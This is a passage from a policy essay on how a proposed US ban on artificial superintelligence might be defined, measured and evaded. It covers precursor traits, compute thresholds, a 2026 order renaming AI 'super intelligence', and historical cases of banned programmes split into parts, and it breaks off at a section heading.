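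Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of these traits, even for use inside the company. If internal use were allowed, a laboratory could keep its strongest model off the market and use it privately to build the next one.

Precursor traits answer the lawyers' objection, because evaluators can look for them before anyone has built superintelligence. Developers already test for several of them before a release. But most of the traits come in degrees, and the bill sets no thresholds. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, a spam filter that retrains itself each night loosely modifies its own functions, and a chemistry tutoring program helps a little with weapons, as a textbook does.

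How much of this the bill would catch depends on how "could lead to" is read. On one reading, Congress has already decided that the six traits could lead to superintelligence, so any system that displays one of them is illegal, including the poker program. On the other, a prosecutor must also show that the trait could lead to superintelligence in the particular system. The poker program would then be legal, because bluffing at poker couldn't lead to superintelligence. But every serious case would depend on a forecast about the future of AI, with an expert on each side, and "could" is such a weak word that the prosecution would usually have an argument.

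If the six traits are only examples, the phrase covers even more. Better memory, longer planning or cheaper chips could each lead to superintelligence, so a company would have no complete list to check its product against.

### Does the bill already cover today's models?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason on 19 November that it does, citing the press release that accompanied the bill. In it, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both are listed traits. Schlangen wrote that one could argue about whether a given model "greatly" accelerates research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

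This is a strong point about the wording, but it is weaker as a prediction of what courts would do, because the rest of the bill makes little sense if the best current models are already banned. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department. Few companies would be left to charter if a permanent ban had already removed their products. Judges generally try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, so they would probably look for a higher threshold. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and has spoken of medical breakthroughs that the technology could bring.

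But a company cannot plan around what judges will probably do, especially when the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Roughly, a person is reckless when he knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. An executive who had read the sponsors' press release would find it hard to deny knowing of the risk.

The breadth also makes the law easier to evade. If a law literally covers half the software industry, officials will have to choose whom to prosecute, and companies will lobby for a reading that spares them. They could reasonably say that Congress can't have meant spam filters. Once officials accept that the law can't be read literally, the two sides will argue over how much narrower the reading should be, and the companies will have the advantage of knowing far more about their own systems.

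### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" early in November. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

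A ban on self-improvement has an advantage over a ban on superintelligence because it concerns something a company does. Investigators could ask who designed the last three models, and with what help. But AI already helps design AI to some extent, so the law would have to set a limit on that help.

According to Reason, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated a day before Casar's post that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research and development.

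Some arithmetic shows what this would mean for a statute. Call the earlier rate of improvement 1, so that the new rate is 2 and the increase is 1. If AI caused a share *x* of that increase, then without AI the rate would have been 2 − *x*, and AI multiplied progress by

2 / (2 − *x*).

"Most" of the acceleration means *x* is between a half and one, so AI had multiplied the rate of progress by between 1.33 and 2. This estimate is rough because researchers were already using some AI in the earlier period, and progress on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, may not carry over to the rest of research.

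METR's estimate is consistent with AI research speeding up by a third or doubling in speed. Doubling sounds like "greatly accelerating" the research, but a one-third increase sounds more like the effect of a good new tool. A company and a prosecutor could therefore accept METR's numbers and still disagree about whether the company was breaking the law.

Congress could put a numerical threshold in the bill, such as banning any system that multiplies the rate of AI progress by more than 1.5. The law would then depend entirely on measuring that multiplier. Nobody can observe how fast a laboratory would have progressed without AI, and the people best placed to estimate it work at the laboratory.

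Congress could instead forbid AI from designing its successors without human direction. A company could evade that rule by having the system propose 300 changes a day, paying an engineer to approve them all in a morning, and describing the work as human research with AI assistance. If the engineer rushed, that description would be nearly meaningless, but the paperwork would look identical to that of a careful engineer whose work did fit it.

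### Counting computation

An amount of computing is easier to check than an ability. Engineers measure training in operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For the most common kind of language model, the total is roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short chunks of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵.

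That model would be just large enough to count as advanced AI under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, since the act's pause applies from 10²⁵ operations, as Stan reports. It would be far too small for the federal testing programme proposed in an earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would cover systems above 10²⁶ operations.

Training compute is the closest AI policy has come to a quantity that can be counted like howitzer shells. A company can calculate the total before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Renaming the model doesn't change the total.

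A limit on computing is a weak test because computing is only a stand-in for ability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit in the Sanders bill would treat a model that is now outdated as advanced. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed were to halve every year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years, which is far below the limit, even if nobody had tried to evade it.

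Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it work longer on each question, which a limit on training does not cover. And they can spread the work over several models, each under the limit.

The sponsors of S. 5493 seem to have understood that a number like this is too crude for a permanent ban. Crossing it triggers a temporary pause and then a charter requirement, while the ban on superintelligence itself, which carries prison sentences, depends on the vaguer wording about ability.

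### Forbidding the research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders figure. Its drafters knew that better methods would gradually make any such limit useless, so they also restricted research that would, broadly, make AI more capable, make it cheaper to train, or help people hide a violation.

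Restricting the research is the earliest point at which a ban could take effect, because it doesn't require waiting for a dangerous ability to appear. A company couldn't avoid the restriction by insisting that it is not aiming for superintelligence, since the restriction applies whatever the aim.

A definition this broad also covers a great deal of ordinary science. A faster way to multiply large tables of numbers would help a company train language models, but also help meteorologists and people who design phone cameras. A method for shrinking a speech model to run on a hearing aid's tiny battery might also work on much larger models. Governments would need either a long list of exemptions or a licensing office with very good judgment.

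Exemptions bring back the problem of relabeling. If weather forecasting is exempt, some AI research will be called weather research, just as commercial whaling was called science. Inspectors would have an even harder job than the judges in the whaling case, who had a count of whales, because an idea for a better training method can fit on a whiteboard. Restricting such ideas also means restricting what people may publish, which in the United States would immediately start a fight over free speech.

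### Leaving the details to regulators

Supporters of a ban answer most of these complaints by saying that laws often begin with a broad rule and leave the details to a regulator. Their usual example is drug regulation. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but it did not list the safe drugs or specify how many patients a trial should have. The Food and Drug Administration worked out the details over decades. Few people think Congress should have waited until it could define safety exactly.

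The reply works well for the part of S. 5493 that resembles drug law. The new department would write rules, review companies' plans and approve systems before public release, and it could change a threshold when the science changed. The 2025 bill would similarly let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of advanced AI by rule, although Congress would have to approve it, according to CongressDocket, an unofficial tracker of legislation. The bill also lists long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance among the features of artificial superintelligence, so even a bill about testing needed some description of the systems that raised concern.

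The comparison with drugs is less convincing for the outright ban. A company can try a new drug on 30 volunteers, and if it is poisonous, the harm mostly stops with them. The sponsors fear that building a superintelligence, even just to test it, could harm people outside the test. A drug also stays the same molecule after approval, while a developer can give an approved model new tools or further training the following week.

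American courts can also strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A promise that a department will explain later would do little to help an engineer who has to decide now whether to start a training run, because the pause would begin at once, before the department had any staff.

Delegation also lets officials who dislike a ban narrow it by rule, which draws less attention than asking Congress to repeal it. The lawyers who narrowed "torture" in 2002 worked for the government that was supposed to obey the statute. Rules open to public comment would be much harder to abuse than a secret memo, and the 2025 bill adds a further protection by requiring Congress to approve any new definition. But congressional approval is slow, and AI systems may have changed by the time a committee has held its hearings.

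### One system under every definition

Suppose a company called Northlight has built a system called Quill, using 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Quill does 90 per cent of the company's AI research. It picks the experiments, writes the code and interprets the results. Twenty people check its work. Quill is useless at physical tasks, such as guiding a robot to unload a dishwasher, and it is a poor negotiator.

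Quill is not superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires social skills, or by the *Statement*'s, which requires skill at essentially all cognitive tasks. Northlight could truthfully say so, and could keep saying so as long as it didn't improve Quill's negotiating, even if Quill were by then designing systems that nobody at the company understood.

Whether an AI system meets the first half of the definition in S. 5493 depends on how one counts. Suppose assessors test Quill against skilled people on 100 tasks, of which 60 are desk work and 40 involve physical work or dealing with people face to face. Quill wins 55 of the desk tasks and 2 of the others, so it beats humans at 57 of the 100, which is most of them. The assessors then sort the same tasks into ten domains, with four for desk work, such as mathematics and programming, and six for the rest, such as nursing and carpentry.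 Quill leads in only four of the ten, which is not most. If they instead exclude the 40 non-desk tasks because they decide that work such as carpentry is not cognitive, Quill wins 55 of the remaining 60. Northlight's lawyers would argue for counting by domain and including carpentry, because Quill would then not meet this part of the definition.

The second half concerns whether Quill could destroy or disempower humanity. Quill's clumsiness is somewhat reassuring, but a system with money can pay people to do physical tasks. Northlight would hire an expert to say that the danger was speculative, which might be true.

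Quill has the first precursor trait because it automates AI research. Northlight's best defence is that Quill only assists, since 20 people check its work. But that defence depends on "automate" meaning complete automation, and the definition also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research without fully automating it.

| Definition | Does it cover Quill? | Northlight's way out | What else it could catch |
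|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom; the *Statement* | No | Leave some weakness in place | Very little |
| S. 5493, human performance | Depends on the count | Argue for counting by domain | A chatbot that beats average adults |
| S. 5493, destruction or disempowerment | Nobody can say | Call the danger speculative | Perhaps a strong hacking tool |
| S. 5493, precursor traits | Yes | Say that people do the research | Coding assistants, poker programs |
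| Training above 10²⁵ operations | No | None needed | A large video generator with no research skills |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes, on both training and research | Present the research as something else | A hearing-aid firm shrinking its speech model |

A computing limit gives the clearest answers in the table, but at the level chosen in the Sanders bill it gives the wrong one. Quill is below that limit, while a large video generator might be above it. Lowering the limit to MIRI's figure would cover Quill, but also many models that do nothing alarming.

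A drafter worried mainly about systems like Quill would do best to start from the first precursor trait and tighten it. The law could apply only to organisations that train models using more than a fairly low amount of computing, which would exempt the poker program and most university laboratories. It could say that a person counts as directing the research only if they have time to understand it. Northlight could still argue about what understanding means, but it would have to do so using its own records of who approved what and how quickly.

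Such a law would ban a way of doing research rather than superintelligence itself, on the theory that this is how somebody would build it. Búzás's norm-law gap would exist from the first day, because the public fears a machine that can overpower everyone, while the law would punish automated research on too many chips. A company could break the law without doing anything that most people find shameful, or obey it while building the machine they fear.

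## What happened when the US government called all AI super intelligence?

A taboo on superintelligence depends on what people ordinarily understand by the word, however a statute defines it. That meaning was already loosening in 2025, when technology companies began using "superintelligence" in their advertising. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", including software that recommends films.

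### The word as an advertisement

Until about 2025, the usual name for what the leading companies wanted to build was *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The term became awkward as models improved, because people could not agree on whether a given model qualified. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. In August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had already said he preferred "powerful AI".

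Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, while it was reportedly offering some researchers more than 100 million dollars to join. A month later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, which described an assistant that knows its users deeply, helps them with their goals and might run on glasses. In November Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He wanted systems that stay under human control and mostly work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis.

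Neither product would have to be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. A machine that can only diagnose diseases, even if it diagnoses every one better than any doctor, falls far short of that, and an assistant in a pair of glasses could be very useful without beating the best humans at anything. The companies used the word more broadly because it impressed recruits and investors and using it created no legal duties.

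What a company calls its own system is poor evidence of what the system can do, with or without a ban. Companies gain by exaggerating in their advertising, but a ban would give them a reason to understate what their systems can do. If Congress passed the Sanders bill, which includes prison terms, the lawyers who had allowed the word "superintelligence" on a recruitment page would quickly remove it. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, would have a particular problem because the word is in its name.

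### From a speech to an order

By September 2026 AI was so unpopular that the president's advisers warned it could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. People were protesting against data centres and feared for their jobs, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that they did not fully understand the systems they were building. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that Trump responded partly by polling followers on his social network, Truth Social, about a new name. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of these polls.

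On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake", and that all United States documents would now call it super intelligence. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in". In the same speech he complained that people who once warned about global warming had renamed it climate change.

The State Department acted the same day. *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026) quoted an email telling staff in the bureau that runs American missions to the UN to change every reference in their "documents and positions". Trump then held another vote, which did not include the old name as an option. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 responses favoured "super intelligence"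 over "superior intelligence".

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Its legal effect is smaller than its title suggests.

| Kind of text | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| New federal letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy papers | Agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI", as far as the law allows |
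| Acts of Congress | None, since only Congress can amend them |
| Existing regulations, contracts and grants | None, unless an agency later amends them |
| State laws and private documents | None |

The order takes its definition of super intelligence from an existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It includes both a model that can do a scientist's job and a program that predicts when a lift will need repairs.

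Trump's order gives the new name to all AI, but his argument for the name concerns only the most capable systems. He argues in the preamble that "today's frontier systems" do far more than imitate pieces of human intelligence. That is a reasonable claim about the best models of 2026, and "super" might suit some of them.

Lawyers mostly worried about having two vocabularies. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out that organisations may now read about "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their suppliers' questionnaires still use "AI". A hospital might have to explain to its staff that a federal notice about super intelligence concerns the appointment-booking software it bought three years ago.

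### The missing definition

The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress to enact and to consider changes to the existing definition of AI. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition and mentioned no new one. Kratsios may have delivered a draft without publishing it.

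This task could matter more than all the website changes. The law firm Wiley expects any new definition to affect the laws that fund federal AI research and standards, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). If Congress replaced one term with the other, the legal term "super intelligence" would cover even lift-repair software. A later ban on superintelligence could still work, because an act can define a word for its own purposes, but its drafters would have to explain that they meant something different. If Kratsios instead proposed a definition that covered only systems far beyond human ability, those drafters could borrow it, but most of the new federal web pages would then be using the term incorrectly.

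### The accord and the companies

On the day of the order, senior executives of six companies signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. A Deadline headline, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called it a "morally binding" pact of self-regulation. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

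Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that some of the executives beside Trump kept saying "AI" despite the accord. Musk caught himself and switched to "SI". Huang was the keenest to adopt the new term. When he slipped and said "AI" at the White House, he told the audience, "I am going to get good at this", and he had recently started calling data centres "superintelligence factories".

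No company would discuss the change with Lawler on the record. Some representatives said privately that their companies broadly supported it and would use "SI" with the president and the federal government. Others did not expect the term to catch on elsewhere. One person compared it to "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, which many oil executives adopted.

### Federal agencies after two months

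Trump kept using the name for new projects. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Two weeks earlier he had called the same idea an "AI Force".

Giella found that officials had mostly complied by December, but not consistently. A State Department page on Pax Silica, an agreement on the AI supply chain, called it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization. The White House page carrying the order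 still had a menu link labelled "Lead the World in AI".

These lapses look more like office habit than resistance. Scientists probably named their projects before the order and didn't want to change the acronyms. But the lapses suggest that the people writing the pages see "SI" as a required substitute for "AI", with the same meaning.

Some politicians openly refused to use the new name. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, also defended the older meaning of "super intelligence". He wrote on 1 December that from the new year Congress would say "SI" only about a frontier language model that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".

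### How the word loses its meaning

The order performs two operations at once. It relabels artificial intelligence, whose name had become unpopular, and it dilutes superintelligence, the thing campaigners want to ban. Dilution is easiest to see as a loss of information. A label tells people something about danger only if speakers use it more often for dangerous systems than for harmless ones, so its value depends on the ratio

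P(label | dangerous) / P(label | harmless).

Suppose that one AI system in 1,000 is dangerous, and that experts call 90 per cent of the dangerous systems superintelligent but only 1 per cent of the harmless ones, a ratio of 90 to 1. For a stranger who hears a system called superintelligent, the chance that it is dangerous rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 12, which is high enough to justify an inspection. If everybody calls every system superintelligent, both percentages become 100 and the ratio falls to 1. The label is still accurate by the new definition, but the chance stays at one in 1,000 after the stranger hears it.

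A developer can narrow the definition of superintelligence until its own dangerous system escapes the label, which lowers the numerator of the same fraction, P(label | dangerous). Dilution instead raises the denominator, P(label | harmless). Narrowing requires a legal argument about each system, while dilution only requires people to keep applying the label to harmless ones.

Renaming AI took little work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards. NIST created a web page on AI in 2017 and edited it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The page, *Super intelligence* (2017), now describes NIST's "super intelligence efforts" in testing, standards and best practices. Its main illustration has icons for health, energy, cars and manufacturing, and the caption for blind readers still says that they represent areas of AI. A visitor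 who knew only Bostrom's definition would wrongly conclude that NIST had worked for nine years on machines cleverer than all of humanity.

The federal government's definition would make a ban on superintelligence harder for its supporters to explain. The White House has launched a competition in which children explore "super intelligence". If a parent whose daughter has entered hears that Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, they may well think he wants to ban the program she used. An opponent of the bill could encourage that mistake without saying anything false by the government's definition. Critics already say that some of the bill's loose wording covers today's models, so its sponsors could not dismiss the parent's worry as mere confusion.

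Spelling helps readers tell the two meanings apart, since the government writes "Super Intelligence" while researchers and companies usually write "superintelligence", but the two sound the same in speech. The bill's title makes the distinction clearer because it includes "artificial", the adjective Trump wanted to remove. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban on "artificial superintelligence" almost three weeks before his speech.

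### Image, loyalty or the ban

The best supported explanation for the order is that it was meant to improve AI's image. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called it an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Lawler reported that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that public hostility would slow AI down. Trump's stated reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. His remark about climate change suggests that he sees a new name as a way to win an argument.

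Loyalty explains the companies' behaviour better than it explains the order. If executives had thought "super intelligence" was the better brand, they would have used it with customers. Most of those who spoke to Lawler used it only with the president or did not expect much from it. Trump had made refusing riskier by calling people who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported in late November that he meant to make the term compulsory in the United States, but an order to federal agencies cannot bind anyone else. Huang is a partial exception because he applied the term to data centres, the part of the industry that neighbours most object to. That looks like an attempt to persuade people outside the White House.

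The most worrying possibility is that Trump wanted to take the word away from the people trying to ban superintelligence. The timing fits, since Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd, the day after Trump renamed AI. Trump also told the UN that he would encourage super intelligence while others wanted to stop it. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted at once that the new name was already a term of art, so somebody in the government could have warned him.

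But the Truth Social polls are strong evidence against such a plan. A president who wanted to capture the campaigners' word would not have let his followers choose "superior intelligence", which would have left that word alone. Walker found it unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the existing concept at all, and the White House did not immediately answer her question about it. The order also does fairly well on two of the checks for evasion, since Trump stated the definition in public and it covers every country's AI, including China's. Only the timing looks suspicious, and the protests and the approaching election explain it as well as evasion does.

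Intention matters less here than it did with the torture memos. A lawyer who narrows a definition has to know which conduct he is protecting, but a president can dilute a word by accident, and this causes the campaigners the same problem as diluting it deliberately.

### Could the name make people more afraid?

The public did not like the name at first. In a YouGov poll from the week of the order, which Lawler cites, 53 per cent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence". The Truth Social result doesn't really contradict this, because Trump's followers are an unusual group and he didn't offer the old name as an option. YouGov asked its question before most people had seen the new name in use, so the poll can't show whether they would get used to it. It also measured which name people liked, and a person can dislike a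 name because it sounds silly without finding it frightening.

There is good reason to think the new name might frighten people. "Artificial" suggests an imitation that falls short of the real thing, like artificial flowers or cream, while "super" suggests something that goes beyond it. Campaigners have spent years trying to persuade people that companies are close to building machines more capable than humans, and the government now uses a term that seems to support that claim. *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (Thorne, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's point that the term can make a prediction sound like a description of something that already exists.

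Trump has had trouble separating the reassuring sense of "superintelligence" from the alarming one. On 4 December he said that the technology was super and not artificial, then added, "Sometimes it might be too super." The industry has the same difficulty. Meta sells "personal superintelligence" and signed an accord that uses the word for all AI, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

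Some criticism came from the right. Sammons (2026), in *No, It’s Not “Super Intelligence”*, an opinion piece in the Catholic magazine Crisis, thought that most of Trump's renamings were fairly harmless but that this one could do wide damage. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate.

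If people judge the term "super intelligence" by the products it now covers, it will become milder, as "smart" did after manufacturers put it on televisions and refrigerators. But the term could instead make ordinary chatbots seem sinister. The first outcome is more likely in quiet times, because people use chatbots every day and rarely think about what federal agencies call them. A serious accident could quickly reverse this, because journalists could use the government's own term to report that a super intelligence had caused it.

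Experiments on euphemisms such as "enhanced interrogation" compared a pleasant name with an ugly one. They don't settle how people would react to calling AI "superintelligence", because it isn't obvious which of those two names is more pleasant. Researchers could test this cheaply by describing the same planned data centre to one group as an "AI data centre" and to another as a "superintelligence factory", then asking people in both groups whether they would want to live near it.

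### What campaigners now say

Campaigners still use the word. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Lieu's promise to reserve the term for the most capable models would preserve its old meaning in Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January.

In November, Casar moved to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement because, he said, he hoped to win Republican votes, not because "super intelligence" had lost its meaning. "Recursive self-improvement" would still be hard to stretch to cover all AI, because nobody could plausibly say that lift-repair software designs its own successors.

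The same is true of "smarter-than-human AI", a phrase that some campaigners used well before 2026. Listeners can see that a film recommender isn't smarter than a human, while "super" is vague enough to attach to anything. But a replacement for "superintelligence" would start with much less stigma, because it would lack the associations that the word got from Bostrom's book and a good deal of science fiction. Switching would also show opponents that a government can make campaigners abandon a word in a few weeks by using it for everything.

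## Can a banned project be split into permitted parts?

A forbidden project can be split up without renaming or redefining anything, because each part can have an honest name and a respectable use. But a project split up to keep it going can look much like one that ended and left a few useful parts behind. People still disagree about which happened to an American surveillance programme and to Iran's nuclear weapons research, though both are fairly well documented.

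### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of September 11, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Total Information Awareness (TIA), a programme to look for terrorists in credit card, medical, travel and police records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, DARPA had $137.5 million in the 2003 budget year for the separate research programmes that might go into the system, but only $10 million for combining them into a prototype. Much of the research had other uses, such as translating foreign documents.

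Early in 2003 Congress demanded a detailed report on TIA by 20 May and threatened to cut off its funding otherwise. The resulting *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) replaced "Total" in the program's name with "Terrorism", which kept the initials. DARPA explained that the original name had given some people the impression that TIA was compiling dossiers on American citizens, according to Route Fifty's *TIA swaps 'Terrorism' for 'Total'* (2003).

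Despite the new name, negotiators from both houses voted on 24 September to cut off funding for TIA and the office that ran it, but let some of the work continue in other offices and agencies, as IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported. The final act also made an exception for certain counterterrorism tools, which Congress described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work done entirely overseas or entirely against non-US citizens.

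In 2006 the *National Journal* article *TIA Lives On* traced two parts of TIA to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The TIA prototype had been renamed "Basketball", and Genoa II, software to help analysts foresee attacks, had become "Topsail". PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games* put the two contracts at $19 million and $3.7 million. The best evidence of continuity, reported in *TIA Lives On*, is that the 2002 contract papers for the TIA prototype and a later Defense Department document on Basketball described the system in identical words, as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype" that would give early warning and help officials decide. The later document also showed that funding continued until at least September 2004.

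The prototype survived, and it was more important than its share of the budget suggests. Schneier on Security's *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (2006) describes it as the core architecture that would have integrated TIA's other tools. The record does not show that anyone used it on Americans' private data. In December 2005, newspapers revealed that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international calls without warrants. This made people suspect a connection, but a shared headquarters is weak evidence of one.

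People also disagree about whether the transfer defied Congress. The act allowed some of the work to continue, and members who had read its annex presumably accepted this, so PR Watch oversimplified when it wrote that lawmakers had directed an end to TIA and that officials merely moved and renamed it. To a large extent, Congress itself split the programme. It abolished the name and the office that the public objected to, kept some of the tools for use on foreigners, and put the details in an annex that voters could not read.

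### Iran's nuclear work after 2003

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) drew on the agency's own inquiries and on information from Iran and other governments. According to this information, Iranian scientists under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh were working on most aspects of a nuclear bomb by the early 2000s, in projects known as the AMAD Plan. Late in 2003 Iran stopped the plan, recorded the work in full, and cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Fakhrizadeh eventually set up a new defence research organisation, SPND.

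The IAEA concluded that Iran had coordinated its weapons-related work until the end of 2003. Some activities took place later, but "they were not part of a coordinated effort". The best established of these is computer modelling of a nuclear explosive between 2005 and 2009, though the IAEA called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. Another government reported that Iran began a four-year programme around 2006 on a neutron source to set off the chain reaction. Iran denied this, and the IAEA did not confirm it.

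Several of the pieces had innocent uses. Iran said it had developed fast, precise detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and that its oil industry later wanted them for deep wells. The IAEA accepted that civilian use of such detonators was growing, but found that Iran's also had features relevant to a bomb. It reached a similar conclusion about a system for setting off explosives at many points at once, which Iran said was for conventional munitions. An inspector who examined only the detonators could not have told what they were for, but they looked much more suspicious alongside the other work under the same management.

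The IAEA's inspectors would not have detected most of Iran's suspected weapons work through their usual accounting, because they track uranium and plutonium, and work such as modeling an explosion on a computer uses neither. They found no credible sign that Iran had diverted either material in connection with the suspected work.

Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had ever existed, although it confirmed much of the IAEA's information about the organisations involved. It had also altered a suspected explosives test site at Parchin so extensively since 2012 that the IAEA could not inspect it properly. *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) stressed that some of the weapons work had continued into 2009. In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented files that he said came from a secret archive in Tehran. He said they showed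 that Fakhrizadeh planned to announce the end of AMAD and continue sensitive work under the heading of scientific know-how. The IAEA (2018) then restated its finding that the later activities were uncoordinated.

If the files are genuine, they show an intention to split and relabel the programme, but not how much work followed. The IAEA found no credible indications of such work after 2009, and nothing it found had gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and some relevant skills. This record fits both a government that had given up the bomb but kept its scientists employed and one that wanted to be able to restart quickly.

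The Pentagon seems to have kept the prototype that held its project together, under another name, while Iran, if the IAEA is right, gave up the coordination between its project's parts but kept some of the parts. With AI, too, it helps to look at what joins the parts.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that AI could reach a superintelligent level of ability as a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or testing software. He called this *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). Many people who write about superintelligence instead picture one machine that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

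Drexler argues that advances in AI will make it possible to automate human tasks step by step, and eventually all of them. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI will gradually automate that as well. One service will then be to create new services, so a customer who needs something that no existing service provides can order a new one. No single service can do everything, but the collection has no obvious limit. In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI.

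Drexler thought this route could be safer because he saw no reason why knowledge alone should make a system plan or seek power. A translation system, for example, might contain more knowledge of law, chemistry and history than any person has, but its job would still end once it had translated the text.

He also pointed out that developers could build such a collection without cutting up a superintelligent mind. Engineers already make large systems by joining components, such as the vision and planning software in a self-driving car. This makes splitting hard to recognise, because a company that built 50 separate services to escape a ban would look much like one that built 50 because that was easiest.

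Drexler later wrote, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently than he had expected. One difference is that a single language model can translate, write code and plan an experiment, so a company can now offer dozens of services that are all the same model with different instructions. The limits that Drexler expected to come from building each service for one job may exist only in those instructions.

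### The patchwork hypothesis

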